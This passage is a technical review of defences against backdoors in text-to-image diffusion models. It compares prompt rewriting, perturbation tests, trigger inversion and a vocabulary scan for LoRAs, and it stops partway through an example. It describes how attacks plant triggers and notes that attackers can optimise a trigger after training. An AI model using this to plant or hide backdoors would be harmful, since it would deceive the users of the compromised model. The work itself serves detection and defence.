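Some defences change the prompt to disable a trigger, so their success rates show how often ordinary edits would ruin a perturbation test. These defences are meant to stop the trigger from working while keeping the rest of the picture the same, so meeting the first condition, that the trigger still works, counts as a failure for them.

Chew and colleagues (2024) passed each prompt through three steps. They first replaced characters that resemble Latin letters with the actual Latin letters. They then replaced some words with synonyms or translations, such as changing "white cat" to "white gato". Finally, they inserted, deleted or swapped characters at random.

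The share of images showing the target fell from 100% to 0% for two Rickrolling triggers and for two triggers planted with Textual Inversion, a form of the Personalization attack. For VillanDiffusion, it fell from 99% to 28% with the trigger "latte coffee" and from 100% to 30% with "mignneko". At the reduced VillanDiffusion rates, $q$ in the formula above is about 0.3, and a fixed-image backdoor would score barely higher than a clean input.

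Zhang and colleagues later tested this defence against IBA, allowing it to change every word. The attack still worked 35.5% of the time, more often than VillanDiffusion (28%) or Rickrolling (0%). A synonym is usually the same part of speech as the original word, so replacing words with synonyms can leave the sentence structure intact.

Such heavy editing also ruined clean images, lowering the CLIP score between benign prompts and their images from 23.4 to 13.3. The 2024 study reported little loss of quality, so the strength of the edits probably explains the difference.

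### PEPPER and the neighbourhood of a trigger

*PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), a defence from the same research group, uses a language model to rewrite every prompt before the image generator receives it. The model, GPT-4.1 in the main tests, is instructed to use words that differ in meaning from the original but would look the same in a picture, and to add a few unobtrusive details that make the prompt longer. For example, "A photo of beautiful car" became a request for a "stunning metallic chariot" with glossy paint on a city street. The idea comes from an attack on content filters that describes blood as watermelon juice.

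PEPPER uses such distant wording because a backdoor can spread from its trigger to similar words, so a simple synonym can still activate it. In Chew and colleagues' example, EvilEdit had turned "beautiful cat" into a trigger for a zebra, and "pretty neko" ("neko" is Japanese for cat) produced the zebra too.

The 2024 study seems to show the opposite. It found that Textual Inversion moves the trigger away from its old neighbours in the text encoder's output, so similar phrases such as "beautiful automobile" are safe. Both findings could be right because the attacks change different parts of the model. Textual Inversion gives the trigger a new vector and can leave the vectors of other words unchanged. EvilEdit, like SemBD, changes cross-attention matrices, and the inequality suggests that this will also affect nearby phrases.

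The numerical evidence for this spread is weaker. On an EvilEdit backdoor with the trigger "mb pen", replacing 10%, 50% or 100% of words with synonyms left the attack's success rate at 100%, and so did ordinary paraphrasing. PEPPER reduced it to 1%. But "mb" is not an ordinary word and may have no synonym, and a paraphraser might well copy "mb pen" as a name. The test would be more informative if Chew and colleagues had reported how often the trigger remained in the rewritten prompt.

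These are the shares of images that showed the target, as judged by CLIP:

| Attack and trigger | Short prompt, no defence | Short prompt, PEPPER | Long prompt, no defence | Long prompt, PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, first character | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Rickrolling, second character | 100% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 97% | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 56% | 0% | 43% | 3% |
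| VillanDiffusion, "[V]" | 100% | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Textual Inversion, "[V]" | 100% | 1% | 21% | 0% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 100% | 32% | 2% | 3% |
| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 100% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

PEPPER disabled most triggers but did almost nothing against "latte coffee", even though the paper illustrates the method by rewriting that phrase as "beige beverage". The backdoor may extend to descriptions of coffee in general, in which case a rewritten prompt would avoid it only if it no longer described coffee. By contrast, the rewriter could leave out the trigger "[V]", as it did in one published example.

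The failure on "latte coffee" shows how rewriting and the perturbation test can complement each other. A fixed-image trigger that survives rewriting still produces nearly identical images, which UFID can detect. When Chew and colleagues ran UFID on PEPPER's rewritten prompts, the success rate for "latte coffee" in short prompts fell from 100% to 0%. The combination worked less well on EvilEdit's "beautiful cat", a partial backdoor. CLIP still detected the target in 30% of the images, although GPT-4o detected it in none.

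### Long prompts

Even without a defence, most of the triggers in the table were weaker in long prompts than in short ones. The short prompts had the form "a photo of beautiful cat", and the long ones were captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. EvilEdit's success rate fell from 100% to almost nothing, and Textual Inversion's fell to between 21% and 30%.

Chew and colleagues explain this as a dilution of attention. Each region of the image divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens of the prompt. If all $M$ tokens received equal weight, each would get

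$$\frac{1}{M}$$

and a longer prompt would leave less for the trigger. Counting words as tokens, "beautiful cat" would get 40% of the weight in a five-word prompt and 15% in a 13-word one. However, Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to 77 tokens, so $M$ doesn't change. The explanation works only if the padding takes little of the attention that would otherwise go to words.

The two sets of prompts also differed in more than length. In the published examples, the trigger follows the caption as a separate fragment, such as "beautiful cat" after a caption about a person lying on a bed. The cat is the subject of the short prompt, but given the long one, the model may not draw a cat at all, which leaves EvilEdit with nothing to replace. A fairer test would keep the cat as the subject and add details around it.

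The trigger "latte coffee" lost no strength in long prompts, so a backdoor can work in them. VillanDiffusion's original tests used full captions, while EvilEdit's and Textual Inversion's used short templates. This may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because Rickrolling's tests also used captions and its success rate still fell to 50% and 67%.

Adding text to a prompt can stop a trigger from working even if the trigger's own words are unchanged. If the original prompt is short and the variants are much longer, the original may produce the backdoor's target image while the variants produce normal ones, and the test would pass the input as clean. Replacing the surrounding words with about the same number of new ones avoids this problem, but a tester can do that safely only if they know which words form the trigger.

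## When clean outputs are stable too

Long prompts can keep the perturbation test from detecting a trigger. They can also make clean images so similar that a prompt without a trigger looks suspicious. Premise 3 of the test is that this second problem is rare.

No backdoor study appears to have tested this premise on clean inputs that are likely to be stable. Guan and colleagues and Li and colleagues used ordinary captions, caption-like prompts and random noise. The evidence on stable clean inputs comes from research on copied training images and on models whose images lack variety.

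### Memorised prompts

Some prompts make a model reproduce a picture from its training data, usually one that was repeated many times in that data. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) describes near-identical copies that appear even when the random seed changes. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) found that the starting noise seems not to matter for such prompts.

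Carlini and colleagues introduced a detector for memorised prompts in 2023 that closely resembles the perturbation test. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) describes it as generating several images from one prompt with different seeds and taking the smallest pixel distance between any two. A small distance means the model has memorised the picture. Under UFID's rule, images that similar would mean the prompt contains a trigger.

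The similarity is already present at the first denoising step. *Finding NeMo* (2024) runs only that step from ten different starting noises, subtracts each starting noise from the network's first estimate, and compares the ten results in pairs. The highest structural similarity among the pairs was substantially greater for memorised prompts than for others.

The final images from memorised prompts are close copies of a training picture. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports an average similarity to the training picture of 0.90 for memorised prompts and 0.17 for others, and counts anything above 0.7 as a reproduction. If the score is a cosine similarity, two images that each score 0.90 against the same picture must have a similarity to each other of at least 0.62, or about 0.81 if their deviations from the picture are unrelated.

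Changing a prompt's wording may not change the image if the model has memorised it. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) generated 20 images from each of six prompts about Shaw Floors, a flooring brand, and the images were nearly identical across prompts. However, all six prompts were already known to be memorised. Adding a random phrase such as "Iron Man" to the end of one might stop the model from reproducing the memorised image, and UFID would then get varied images.

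A defender could try to screen out memorised prompts first. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures how much the network's first noise estimate changes when the prompt is present, which requires access to the network. At a threshold that flagged 5% of 500 normal prompts, this detector flagged 57.8% of 500 known memorised ones. At a threshold that flagged 1% of normal prompts, it flagged 51.8%. At either threshold, over 40% of memorised prompts would still reach the perturbation test.

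A fixed-image trigger also overrides the starting noise, so it would probably change the first estimate a lot too. A defender who assumes that every prompt flagged by the memorisation detector is clean might therefore miss the trigger.

It is hard to tell how many false alarms memorised prompts would cause in practice. The usual list of 500 memorised prompts comes from a search for duplicated training images, so it doesn't show how often users send such prompts. *Finding DoRI* notes that Stable Diffusion v1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public list. *Broken Memories* (2026) still uses that list and also applies it to versions 1.5 and 2.1.

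### Models with little variety

Distillation trains a model to imitate a slower one in fewer denoising steps. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota and Bau, 2025) compared Stable Diffusion XL, which took 50 steps and 9.22 seconds per image, with a distilled version that took four steps and 0.64 seconds. The distilled model produced visibly similar images from different seeds. It largely settled an image's composition after one step, while the original needed about 30% of its steps.

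They also measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated images with real photographs and is lower when the two sets are more alike. FID rose from 12.74 to 15.52 after distillation, but fell to 10.79 when the original model ran the first step and the distilled model ran the rest. FID covers many prompts, so it is only indirect evidence about images from a single prompt.

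*Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) distinguishes diversity across prompts from diversity within a single prompt. A distilled model may still produce different images for different prompts while producing similar images each time it is given the same one. UFID's threshold can't account for this repetition because the calibration generates only one image from each clean input. Distillation would therefore raise the clean scores but leave the threshold roughly unchanged.

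Preference tuning, which trains a model to score well with a second model that predicts human ratings, can instead make outputs less diverse. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, found that several tuning methods gave similar faces, styles, layouts and lighting even when prompts asked for different ones. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) treats reduced diversity as a known result of optimising such a score too far.

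If images from different prompts look alike, UFID's threshold rises with the clean scores. Depending on which rises more, the tester gets more false alarms or misses more triggers. A test for recurring features has a separate problem. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a prompt for a minimalist picture produced an oily, heavily rendered one. A style backdoor also produces a recurring style that isn't in the prompt, so the test may not distinguish the two.

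Narrow fine-tuning can create something even closer to a trigger. DreamBooth, a common personalisation method, fine-tunes a model so that a unique identifier stands for one subject. For example, someone who fine-tunes a model on a few photos of their dog gets a word that makes the model draw that dog in any scene. The Personalization attack also ties a word to an object, and it is an attack because the user doesn't expect that object.

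In *Memory Triggers*, Naseh, Roh and Houmansadr (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a small set of images from Midjourney, another generator, and made 500 images from each of several prompts about astronauts. The US flag appeared in 24% of images of a child astronaut riding a dog and in 97.8% of images of an astronaut in a Russian spacesuit, although none of the prompts mentioned the United States or a flag.

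BlackMirror filters out ordinary model bias by ignoring changes that don't recur. But if the flag appears in 97.8% of images, all five of BlackMirror's new images would contain it 89% of the time. The researchers don't report results for the same prompts without fine-tuning. Part of the effect probably comes from the original training data, where about 10% of sampled astronaut pictures showed the flag.

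### Prompts that determine the picture

A prompt that names a famous painting leaves the model less to vary. Naseh and colleagues generated 500 images from each of these prompts with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and counted how many were close to Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*:

| Prompt | Images close to the painting |
|---|---|
| Van Gogh starry night | 64.6% |
| A starry night landscape filled with Van Gogh's vibrant colors. | 56.8% |
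| A longer description of the night sky in Van Gogh's style | 41.4% |
| Robots painting Van Gogh masterpieces at night | 18.6% |
| Under this starry night, my rubber wader plotted world domination. | 35.6% |

The similarity cut-off was chosen by hand, so the exact percentages mean little. But the last prompt behaves much like a triggered prompt, since two ordinary words push the images generated from an unrelated sentence towards one picture.

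In *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) tested five models on 767 titles of artworks, albums, films and series, with ten seeds per title. For works with a single well-known image, the share of outputs that resembled it ranged from 40% for Flux Schnell to 62% for Imagen 4. The titles occur in about 6% of the prompts in DiffusionDB, a collection of user-written prompts. Some of those prompts may not refer to the works, because titles such as "The Kiss" are also ordinary phrases.

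Resemblance to the original work is weak evidence of stability here, because an output counted as resembling it if their CLIP similarity was above 0.7, and images from Li and colleagues' benign prompts already averaged 0.75 to 0.82 with each other. The amount of copying is better evidence. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic divided each image into 16 patches and counted those that closely matched a patch of the original. For the works that each model recognised most reliably, an average of 34% to 42% of patches matched for Imagen 4, Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, but only 15% for Flux Schnell.

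Changing one word of a title, such as "The Scream" to "The Shriek", made the original work less likely to appear. A title can therefore act like a trigger word, in that a small edit to it changes the image more than an edit elsewhere in the prompt.

A prompt can also determine the picture by describing it in detail. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, wrote prompts of 250 to 450 words and measured variety with the Vendi Score:

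$$VS = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of images and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of their similarity matrix divided by $n$. The score is an effective number of different images, from 1 if all the images are identical to $n$ if they have nothing in common. The last column below converts the score to a similarity, assuming six images with every pair equally similar (six is the number of seeds in Ruan and colleagues' analysis of prompt length).

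| Model | Vendi Score, DINOv3 encoder | Equivalent similarity of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.92 | 0.82 |
| Flux.1-Krea-Dev | 1.71 | 0.86 |
| CogView4 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Qwen-Image | 1.32 | 0.94 |

Triggered images from VillanDiffusion also had a mean similarity of 0.94 in Li and colleagues' test. The two values aren't strictly comparable because the encoders differ, but most similarity tests would flag six images that amount to 1.32 different ones.

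When Ruan and colleagues cut the prompts to their first few sentences, variety increased on every model. The long prompts had reduced variety even in details they didn't specify, such as hairstyle and background. But *TWIGMA* (2023) found only a weak correlation between the length of user-written prompts and the variety of their images (Kendall's $\tau$ of −0.1, where −1 would be a perfect reverse ranking). Those prompts differ in subject as well as in length.

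Long prompts can also cause a problem in Stable Diffusion v1.4, whose text encoder accepts 77 tokens. If a prompt already fills that limit, software that cuts off the excess will remove UFID's appended phrase, and the model will receive the same prompt five times.

### Why a threshold may not transfer

These inputs change the clean scores in different ways. A few memorised prompts add a small group of very high scores, while distillation can move the whole distribution. Suppose ordinary clean scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the tester sets the threshold at 0.70:

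| Clean inputs | Share above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 2.3% |
| The same, with 1% memorised prompts that score 0.95 | 3.3% |
| A less varied model, mean 0.65 | 16% |
| A much less varied model, mean 0.70 | 50% |

Some models produce much more varied images than others. *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) estimated how many seeds a user can try on one prompt before the images stop looking new: 10 to 20 for Imagen, and 100 to 200 for Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3. A threshold set on either of the latter two could flag far more clean prompts on Imagen.

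A small calibration sample adds to the uncertainty. If 1% of clean prompts give very stable images, a sample of 20 will contain none of them 82% of the time. If the tester runs the whole test on each prompt in the sample and uses the highest score as the threshold, a single memorised prompt could raise the threshold to 0.95, and the test would then miss most backdoors. Even when the sample matches the later prompts, such a threshold gives a false-alarm rate above 10% about one time in eight.

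### One triggered prompt in 10,000

Suppose a service receives a million prompts and one in 10,000 contains a trigger. The detector has a recall of 95% and flags 5% of clean prompts:

| | Prompts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 49,995 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 flagged prompts, about 0.2%, contain a trigger. For half of them to contain one, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500. A tester who sets the threshold at the highest clean score would need roughly 10,500 clean prompts to expect a rate that low, and 52,500 images to score them.

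The published results fall far short of this. Guan and colleagues tested equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts. If their precision and recall follow the usual definitions, UFID flagged about 8% of clean prompts in the best case (VillanDiffusion on face captions) and 28% in the worst (Personalization on Pokémon captions). *Broken Memories* reports how many memorised prompts its detector finds when it flags 1% of ordinary ones. The same measure would be more useful for backdoor detectors than AUROC alone, although even a 1% false positive rate is about 100 times too high for this service.

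Repeating the test does not rule out memorised prompts, because they give the same picture every time. If 1% of clean prompts are always flagged, at most about 1% of flagged prompts will contain a trigger, however many times the test is repeated. If false alarms were independent, each positive result would multiply the odds of a trigger by 19, so the probability would rise from 0.2% after one test to 3.5% after two and 41% after three.

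### What a comparison can resolve

A trusted reference model can show whether stability is specific to the suspect model. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) found that DDPMs trained independently on CIFAR-10 produced nearly indistinguishable images from the same random seed, and found the same consistency between Stable Diffusion models. A tester can therefore give both models the same prompt and noise. If both produce the same picture every time, memorisation or a very specific prompt is the likely explanation.

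If the images are stable in the suspect model but not in the reference model, the cause could be a backdoor, distillation or ordinary fine-tuning. The best reference is a copy of the suspect model from just before the untrusted training, which users of a closed service rarely have. If the attacker planted the backdoor in an earlier model that both were trained from, the reference contains it too, and the comparison will miss the trigger.

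Another check is to remove the suspected trigger from the prompt. If the images stay just as similar, the model or the rest of the prompt accounts for the similarity. If they start to vary, the removed words were responsible, but those words may still be harmless. For example, removing "starry night" from the sentence about the rubber wader would probably make the images vary. Matched controls, such as equally distinctive phrases in the same position, can help distinguish a trigger from a harmless phrase. The check doesn't work for triggers based on sentence structure or overall meaning, because there is no specific phrase to remove.

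Using both comparisons rules out more harmless explanations. A phrase that makes images stable in the suspect model but not in the reference is unlikely to be a famous title or a caption from the shared training data. It could still be a word that someone trained the model to associate with their own dog, and the tester would have to check the model's documentation or ask its owner.

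## Using the test on a candidate trigger

A tester who already suspects a phrase can remove it or compare it with harmless ones. The tester can also keep the phrase intact in every input while replacing all the other words and all the random noise. A service that screens unknown prompts has no candidate phrase, so it has to perturb them without knowing which words might be the trigger.

A tester with a candidate trigger can also run controls, using the same prompts without the candidate or with a harmless word in its place, to measure the candidate's effect. A screening service has only the submitted prompt and a threshold set using other prompts.

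The harder part is getting a candidate. A defender who has only the model must extract one from its weights.

### Reconstructing a trigger in the noise

Trigger inversion uses a trace that noise-based attacks leave in the network. In BadDiffusion, a triggered training example at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_b + (1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,\delta + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_b$ is the target image. The trigger $\delta$ has nearly full weight at the noisy end and none in the finished image. During generation, the network therefore has to remove a little of the trigger at every step along with the noise, and its output contains a weakened copy of the trigger.

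Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, call this the trigger shift. For BadDiffusion, their estimate of the copy's strength simplifies to roughly

$$\lambda_t \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

because a single noising step changes the image very little. With the usual DDPM settings, $\lambda_t$ is about 0.50 at the first denoising step, 0.48 halfway through and 0.16 with 100 steps to go. The trace therefore persists through most of the run.

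The first inversion method for diffusion models came from An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*. They search for a pattern $\tau$ that minimises

$$\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[M(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)] - \lambda\tau\,\big\|$$

where $M$ is the network and $\mathbb{E}_\epsilon$ is an average over many noise draws. The averaging cancels the ordinary noise and leaves the part of the output that $\tau$ causes. A pattern fits well if that part is the same pattern at strength $\lambda$, which they set to 0.5 for DDPMs. Truong and Le's formula explains why 0.5 is a good choice for BadDiffusion. An ideal clean network would behave differently. Its input at the first step is almost all noise, so it would treat nearly the whole pattern as noise and return it at close to full strength.

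An and colleagues use only the first denoising step, where the distribution of the clean input is known. Using later steps would require running the sampler during the search.

*TERD* avoids having to choose $\lambda$. Its method gives the network the same pattern with two different noise draws, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, and compares what is left after subtracting each draw from the network's estimate $F$:

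$$\big\|\,[F(x_1)-\epsilon_1] - [F(x_2)-\epsilon_2]\,\big\|$$

Any multiple of the trigger that the attack adds to the output appears in both brackets and cancels. This is useful because the multiple depends on the attack, and researchers disagree about its value. For TrojDiff, *TERD* lists it as zero, while Truong and Le derive a positive value. An additional term rewards larger patterns, since the search could otherwise settle on no pattern. A second stage generates an image from the first estimate in ten steps, then refines the pattern using that image in place of the unknown target. On CIFAR-10 models, the procedure took 11 to 24 minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

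Truong and Le's method, PureDiffusion, matches the trigger shift over the first 50 denoising steps instead of one, then refines the result with a loss much like TERD's. They also describe a version for defenders who can't see the weights, but the search still needs gradients through the network, and computing those normally requires the weights.

They compared the three methods on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. The "default" triggers below, such as a grey box or a small stop sign, are supplied with the attacks. The "difficult" ones include warning signs and a large stop sign. Each range covers the BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion attacks.

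| Method | Accuracy in its own paper | Truong and Le, default triggers | Truong and Le, difficult triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | 98% to 100% | 28% to 75% | 28% to 38% |
| TERD | 100% | 91% to 97% | 33% to 77% |
| PureDiffusion | Same tests | 100% | 83% to 99% |

Elijah and TERD did much worse in other researchers' tests than in their developers' tests. PureDiffusion's results come from its developers and may be similarly optimistic.

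### Checking a reconstructed trigger

An inversion method returns a pattern even for a clean model, so the defender has to check the pattern. An and colleagues add the pattern to many random noise inputs, generate the images and measure the average distance between pairs. They also measure how noisy the images are, since a strange pattern can make a clean model produce poor images. They get the thresholds from other models known to be clean, or from a classifier trained on clean and backdoored models.

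Truong and Le add a control from the suspect model itself. If the inversion is correct, the pattern should yield the target from almost any noise. They therefore compute the average distance with the pattern, $S_\delta$, and without it, $S_0$, and classify the model as backdoored if

$$S_0 \ge 5\,S_\delta$$

(They call this measure a similarity score, but it is a distance, so a low value means that the images are alike.)

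The factor of 5 is stricter than it looks. Suppose the pattern yields the target with probability $q$ in each image, two copies of the target have a distance of 0, and all other pairs are as far apart as clean images. Then

$$S_\delta = (1-q^2)\,S_0$$

and the model meets the condition only if $q$ is at least 0.89. A mediocre reconstruction of a real trigger would fail. For one model with a stop-sign trigger, the pattern from Elijah produced the target hat in only 28% of images, and the average distance was 0.39. PureDiffusion's pattern for the same trigger and target succeeded in 91%, with a distance of 0.0006. The other 9% must also have been close to the target, or the distance would have been much larger.

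*TERD* gives imperfect reconstruction as one reason to avoid judging a model by its images. The other is that an attacker can choose several targets. With $m$ equally likely targets that differ as much as clean images do, two triggered images show the same target only $1/m$ of the time:

$$S_\delta = \left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)S_0$$

With three targets, $S_0$ is 1.5 times $S_\delta$, far short of 5. A backdoor whose target is a whole class, such as horses, can fail the check for the same reason.

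TERD instead examines the reconstructed pattern. The search tends to shrink the pattern towards zero on a clean model but leaves a sizeable one on a backdoored model. TERD measures the pattern's size with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the pattern shifts a pixel value by $r_i$ without changing the spread of the noise, the divergence for that value is $r_i^2/2$.

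TERD computes the mean and variance of these divergences over the image. A pattern that shifts every value by 0.5 gives a mean divergence of 0.125 and a variance of 0. A patch that shifts 5% of the values by 1 gives a mean of 0.025 and a variance of 0.012. The mean therefore helps detect triggers that cover the whole image, and the variance helps detect small patches.

PureDiffusion uses a KL check alongside its image check and classifies a model as backdoored if either one detects a backdoor. Truong and Le tested the combination on models with three targets and on models whose trigger was constrained to resemble ordinary noise:

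| Check | Three targets: backdoored models detected | Three targets: clean models passed | Noise-like trigger: backdoored models detected | Noise-like trigger: clean models passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 52% | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| KL divergence | 97% | 99% | 24% | 93% |
| Either | 98% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

Each check detects most of the backdoors that the other misses. However, the last row conflicts with the stated rule that a model fails if either check flags it. Under that rule, the combination can't pass more clean models than the stricter check alone, which passes 93% in both experiments. Overall accuracy would then be at most about 96%, not the reported 98%.

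The image check did better on three targets than the calculation above predicts, possibly because the reconstructed pattern led mostly to one target in about half of the models. A tester could replace the average distance with a count of near-identical pairs. Among 20 images spread over three equally likely targets, about 63 of the 190 pairs should show the same picture, while a clean generator should produce hardly any such pairs. This count would not help when the target is a class.

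Only the image check worked for noise-like triggers. *TERD* found that existing attacks with very weak triggers badly damage a model's clean images, so some of these backdoors may be easy to notice anyway.

### Scanning a vocabulary for text triggers

Words are discrete, so a defender can't adjust them gradually as an inversion method adjusts pixel values. But Stable Diffusion's text encoder has only about 49,000 tokens, few enough to score one by one. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) does this for LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small sets of weight changes that users download and add to a base model.

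Their method depends on how training changes a weight matrix. Each training prompt that contains the trigger contributes the product of an error signal $g_i$ and the trigger's embedding, the vector that represents it. If the embedding is roughly the same vector $\bar h$ in every prompt, the contributions add up to

$$\Delta W \approx -\eta\Big(\sum_i g_i\Big)\bar h^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Multiplying this change by the embedding $h$ of any token gives

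$$\Delta W\,h \approx -\eta\Big(\sum_i g_i\Big)(\bar h^{\top} h)$$

which is large when $h$ points in much the same direction as $\bar h$. A defender can therefore search for the trigger by finding the tokens to which $\Delta W$ responds most strongly, without generating any images.

TokenScanner places each token in four templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the token. In every cross-attention layer, it multiplies the sizes of the responses from the two weight matrices that process the text:

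$$S(w) = \text{median}\big(\|\Delta W_K\,h(w)\|\,\|\Delta W_V\,h(w)\|\big)$$

The median covers all layers and templates. If the LoRA changes the text encoder, the method also measures how far each token's embedding has moved.

To judge the whole LoRA, TokenScanner divides the sum of the five highest cross-attention scores by the sum of the 20 highest. The ratio is 0.25 if all 20 are equal and approaches 1 if five are much larger than the rest. For the text encoder, it uses the largest movement of any token. It then compares these values with those of 200 benign reference LoRAs and flags the LoRA if the result reaches the 90th percentile.

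Liu and Zhang tested 120 backdoored LoRAs in each of seven settings. PoisonLoRA is an attack on existing LoRAs, with one version for common keywords and one for secret ones.

| Attack | LoRAs flagged | Trigger token ranked first | Trigger token in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA, object | 100% | 74% | 99% |
| MasqLoRA, style | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| PoisonLoRA, common keyword | 96% | 83% | 98% |
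| PoisonLoRA, secret keyword | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | 80% | 87% | 98% |
| Rickrolling, target attribute | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rickrolling, target prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 96.6% | 89.4% | 99.4% |

The scan also flagged 10.95% of 840 popular public LoRAs treated as benign, about what a 90th-percentile threshold should give. If one public LoRA in 1,000 had a backdoor, the scan would flag more than 100 harmless ones for each backdoored one. Its ranking of tokens is therefore more useful here than whether it flags a LoRA. The scan takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds on Stable Diffusion v1.5, and a tester can then generate images with the five top-ranked tokens.

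These images are necessary because a high rank shows only that the LoRA learned to respond to a token during training. The derivation doesn't depend on the response being harmful. Benign LoRAs often have an advertised activation word, and Liu and Zhang found that such words also produce strong responses.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ranked possible trigger tokens by how strongly they matched the directions that fine-tuning had taught a language model to read. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The trigger ranked just as high in the control. They conclude that one still has to check whether a candidate switches on the backdoor behaviour.

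For each applicable attack setting, Liu and Zhang trained 120 benign LoRAs with the same configuration as the backdoored ones but without the backdoor objective. The scan flagged none of them, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.5% per setting. The secret-keyword version of PoisonLoRA has no such control because it edits an existing LoRA's weights directly. These results make it unlikely that the scan detects only the training configuration. If the control prompts included the trigger word alongside ordinary images, the results would also rule out simple exposure to that word as the explanation.

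### Active regions and exact triggers

The highest-ranked tokens often include pieces of the trigger and tokens with similar embeddings. If "fashion" is the trigger, for example, "fashionable" may also get a high score. Liu and Zhang generated images with such tokens and found that most of the tokens also activated the backdoor. They suggest that training affects a region of tokens around the trigger.

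For the trigger "pass=9071", tested on newer image generators, more than 900 neighbouring tokens had raised scores, though not all of them necessarily activate the backdoor. So many raised scores disrupted detection. If 900 tokens score 10 and the rest score 1, the total of the top five scores divided by the total of the top 20 is 0.25, the lowest possible value. Using the top 1,000 and the top 4,000 raises the ratio to 0.75. Liu and Zhang made the same change, from five to 1,000, and detection returned to 100%.

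Noise triggers have active regions as well. Truong and Le ran each of PureDiffusion's two losses separately and measured how often the resulting pattern produced the target:

| Loss | Target produced | Distance from the true trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger shift only | 92.8% | 29.8 |
| Consistency between noise draws only | 72.9% | 19.3 |
| Both in sequence | 93.1% | 18.3 |

The first pattern is much further from the attacker's trigger than the second, but it works more often. In nearly half of the scenarios tested, the reconstructed trigger produced the target more often than the original did. An attacker can exploit this by optimising the trigger after planting the backdoor. The improved trigger produced the target 100% of the time on a model with 20 epochs (passes through the data) of backdoor training, while the original did so about 90% of the time after 100 epochs.

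Stable images can therefore confirm that a candidate lies in an active region, but not that it is the attacker's trigger. This is enough for deciding whether to use a model, since any input that reliably produces hidden content is a reason to reject the model. Building a filter requires more information, because blocking "fashion" would still let "fashionable" through.

Repairing the model has the same difficulty. An and colleagues used a reconstructed trigger to train the backdoor out of the model, and after 20 updates the attacker's real trigger no longer worked. But when they ran the inversion again, it found another pattern that still produced the target, so they had to add ordinary training on clean images to the repair.

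A tester can map the region of strings that activate the backdoor by reversing the perturbation test, keeping the prompt and seed fixed while changing the candidate. Deleting one token at a time shows which tokens matter, and substituting similar words shows how far the effect extends. This can't identify the attacker's original trigger with certainty, because another string in the region may have a stronger effect.

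### A procedure for validating a candidate

Combining these checks with the earlier comparisons gives a procedure for text candidates:

1. Generate a few pilot images with the candidate in different prompts, and note any object, patch, style or whole picture that recurs.
2. Write about 20 new prompts on varied subjects and choose five random seeds. Keep the prompts fairly short, because some triggers weaken in long ones, and use a sampler that the model normally runs with.
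3. Generate an image for every prompt and seed with the candidate included.
4. Repeat with the candidate removed, and again with control tokens in its place. The controls should include a word that ordinarily has a strong effect on pictures and one that has little.
5. Run the same inputs on a reference model, if there is one. For a LoRA this is simple, since the base model without the LoRA is the version from before the untrusted training.
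6. Compare the similarity of the images across prompts, and count how many show the recurring feature.

Step 2 uses new prompts because some feature will recur by chance in almost any small set of images. BlackMirror's persistence check can automate the count for objects, patches and common styles.

Let $p$ be the share of images with the feature. The candidate's effect in the suspect model, beyond its effect in the reference model, is

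$$E = (p_{\text{suspect, with}} - p_{\text{suspect, without}}) - (p_{\text{reference, with}} - p_{\text{reference, without}})$$

A LoRA might have a backdoor that makes it produce one particular picture of a lighthouse when the prompt contains "orchard". The numbers below are invented. With no added token, neither model produces the lighthouse picture, 3% of the images are black and white, and the mean similarity is 0.60.

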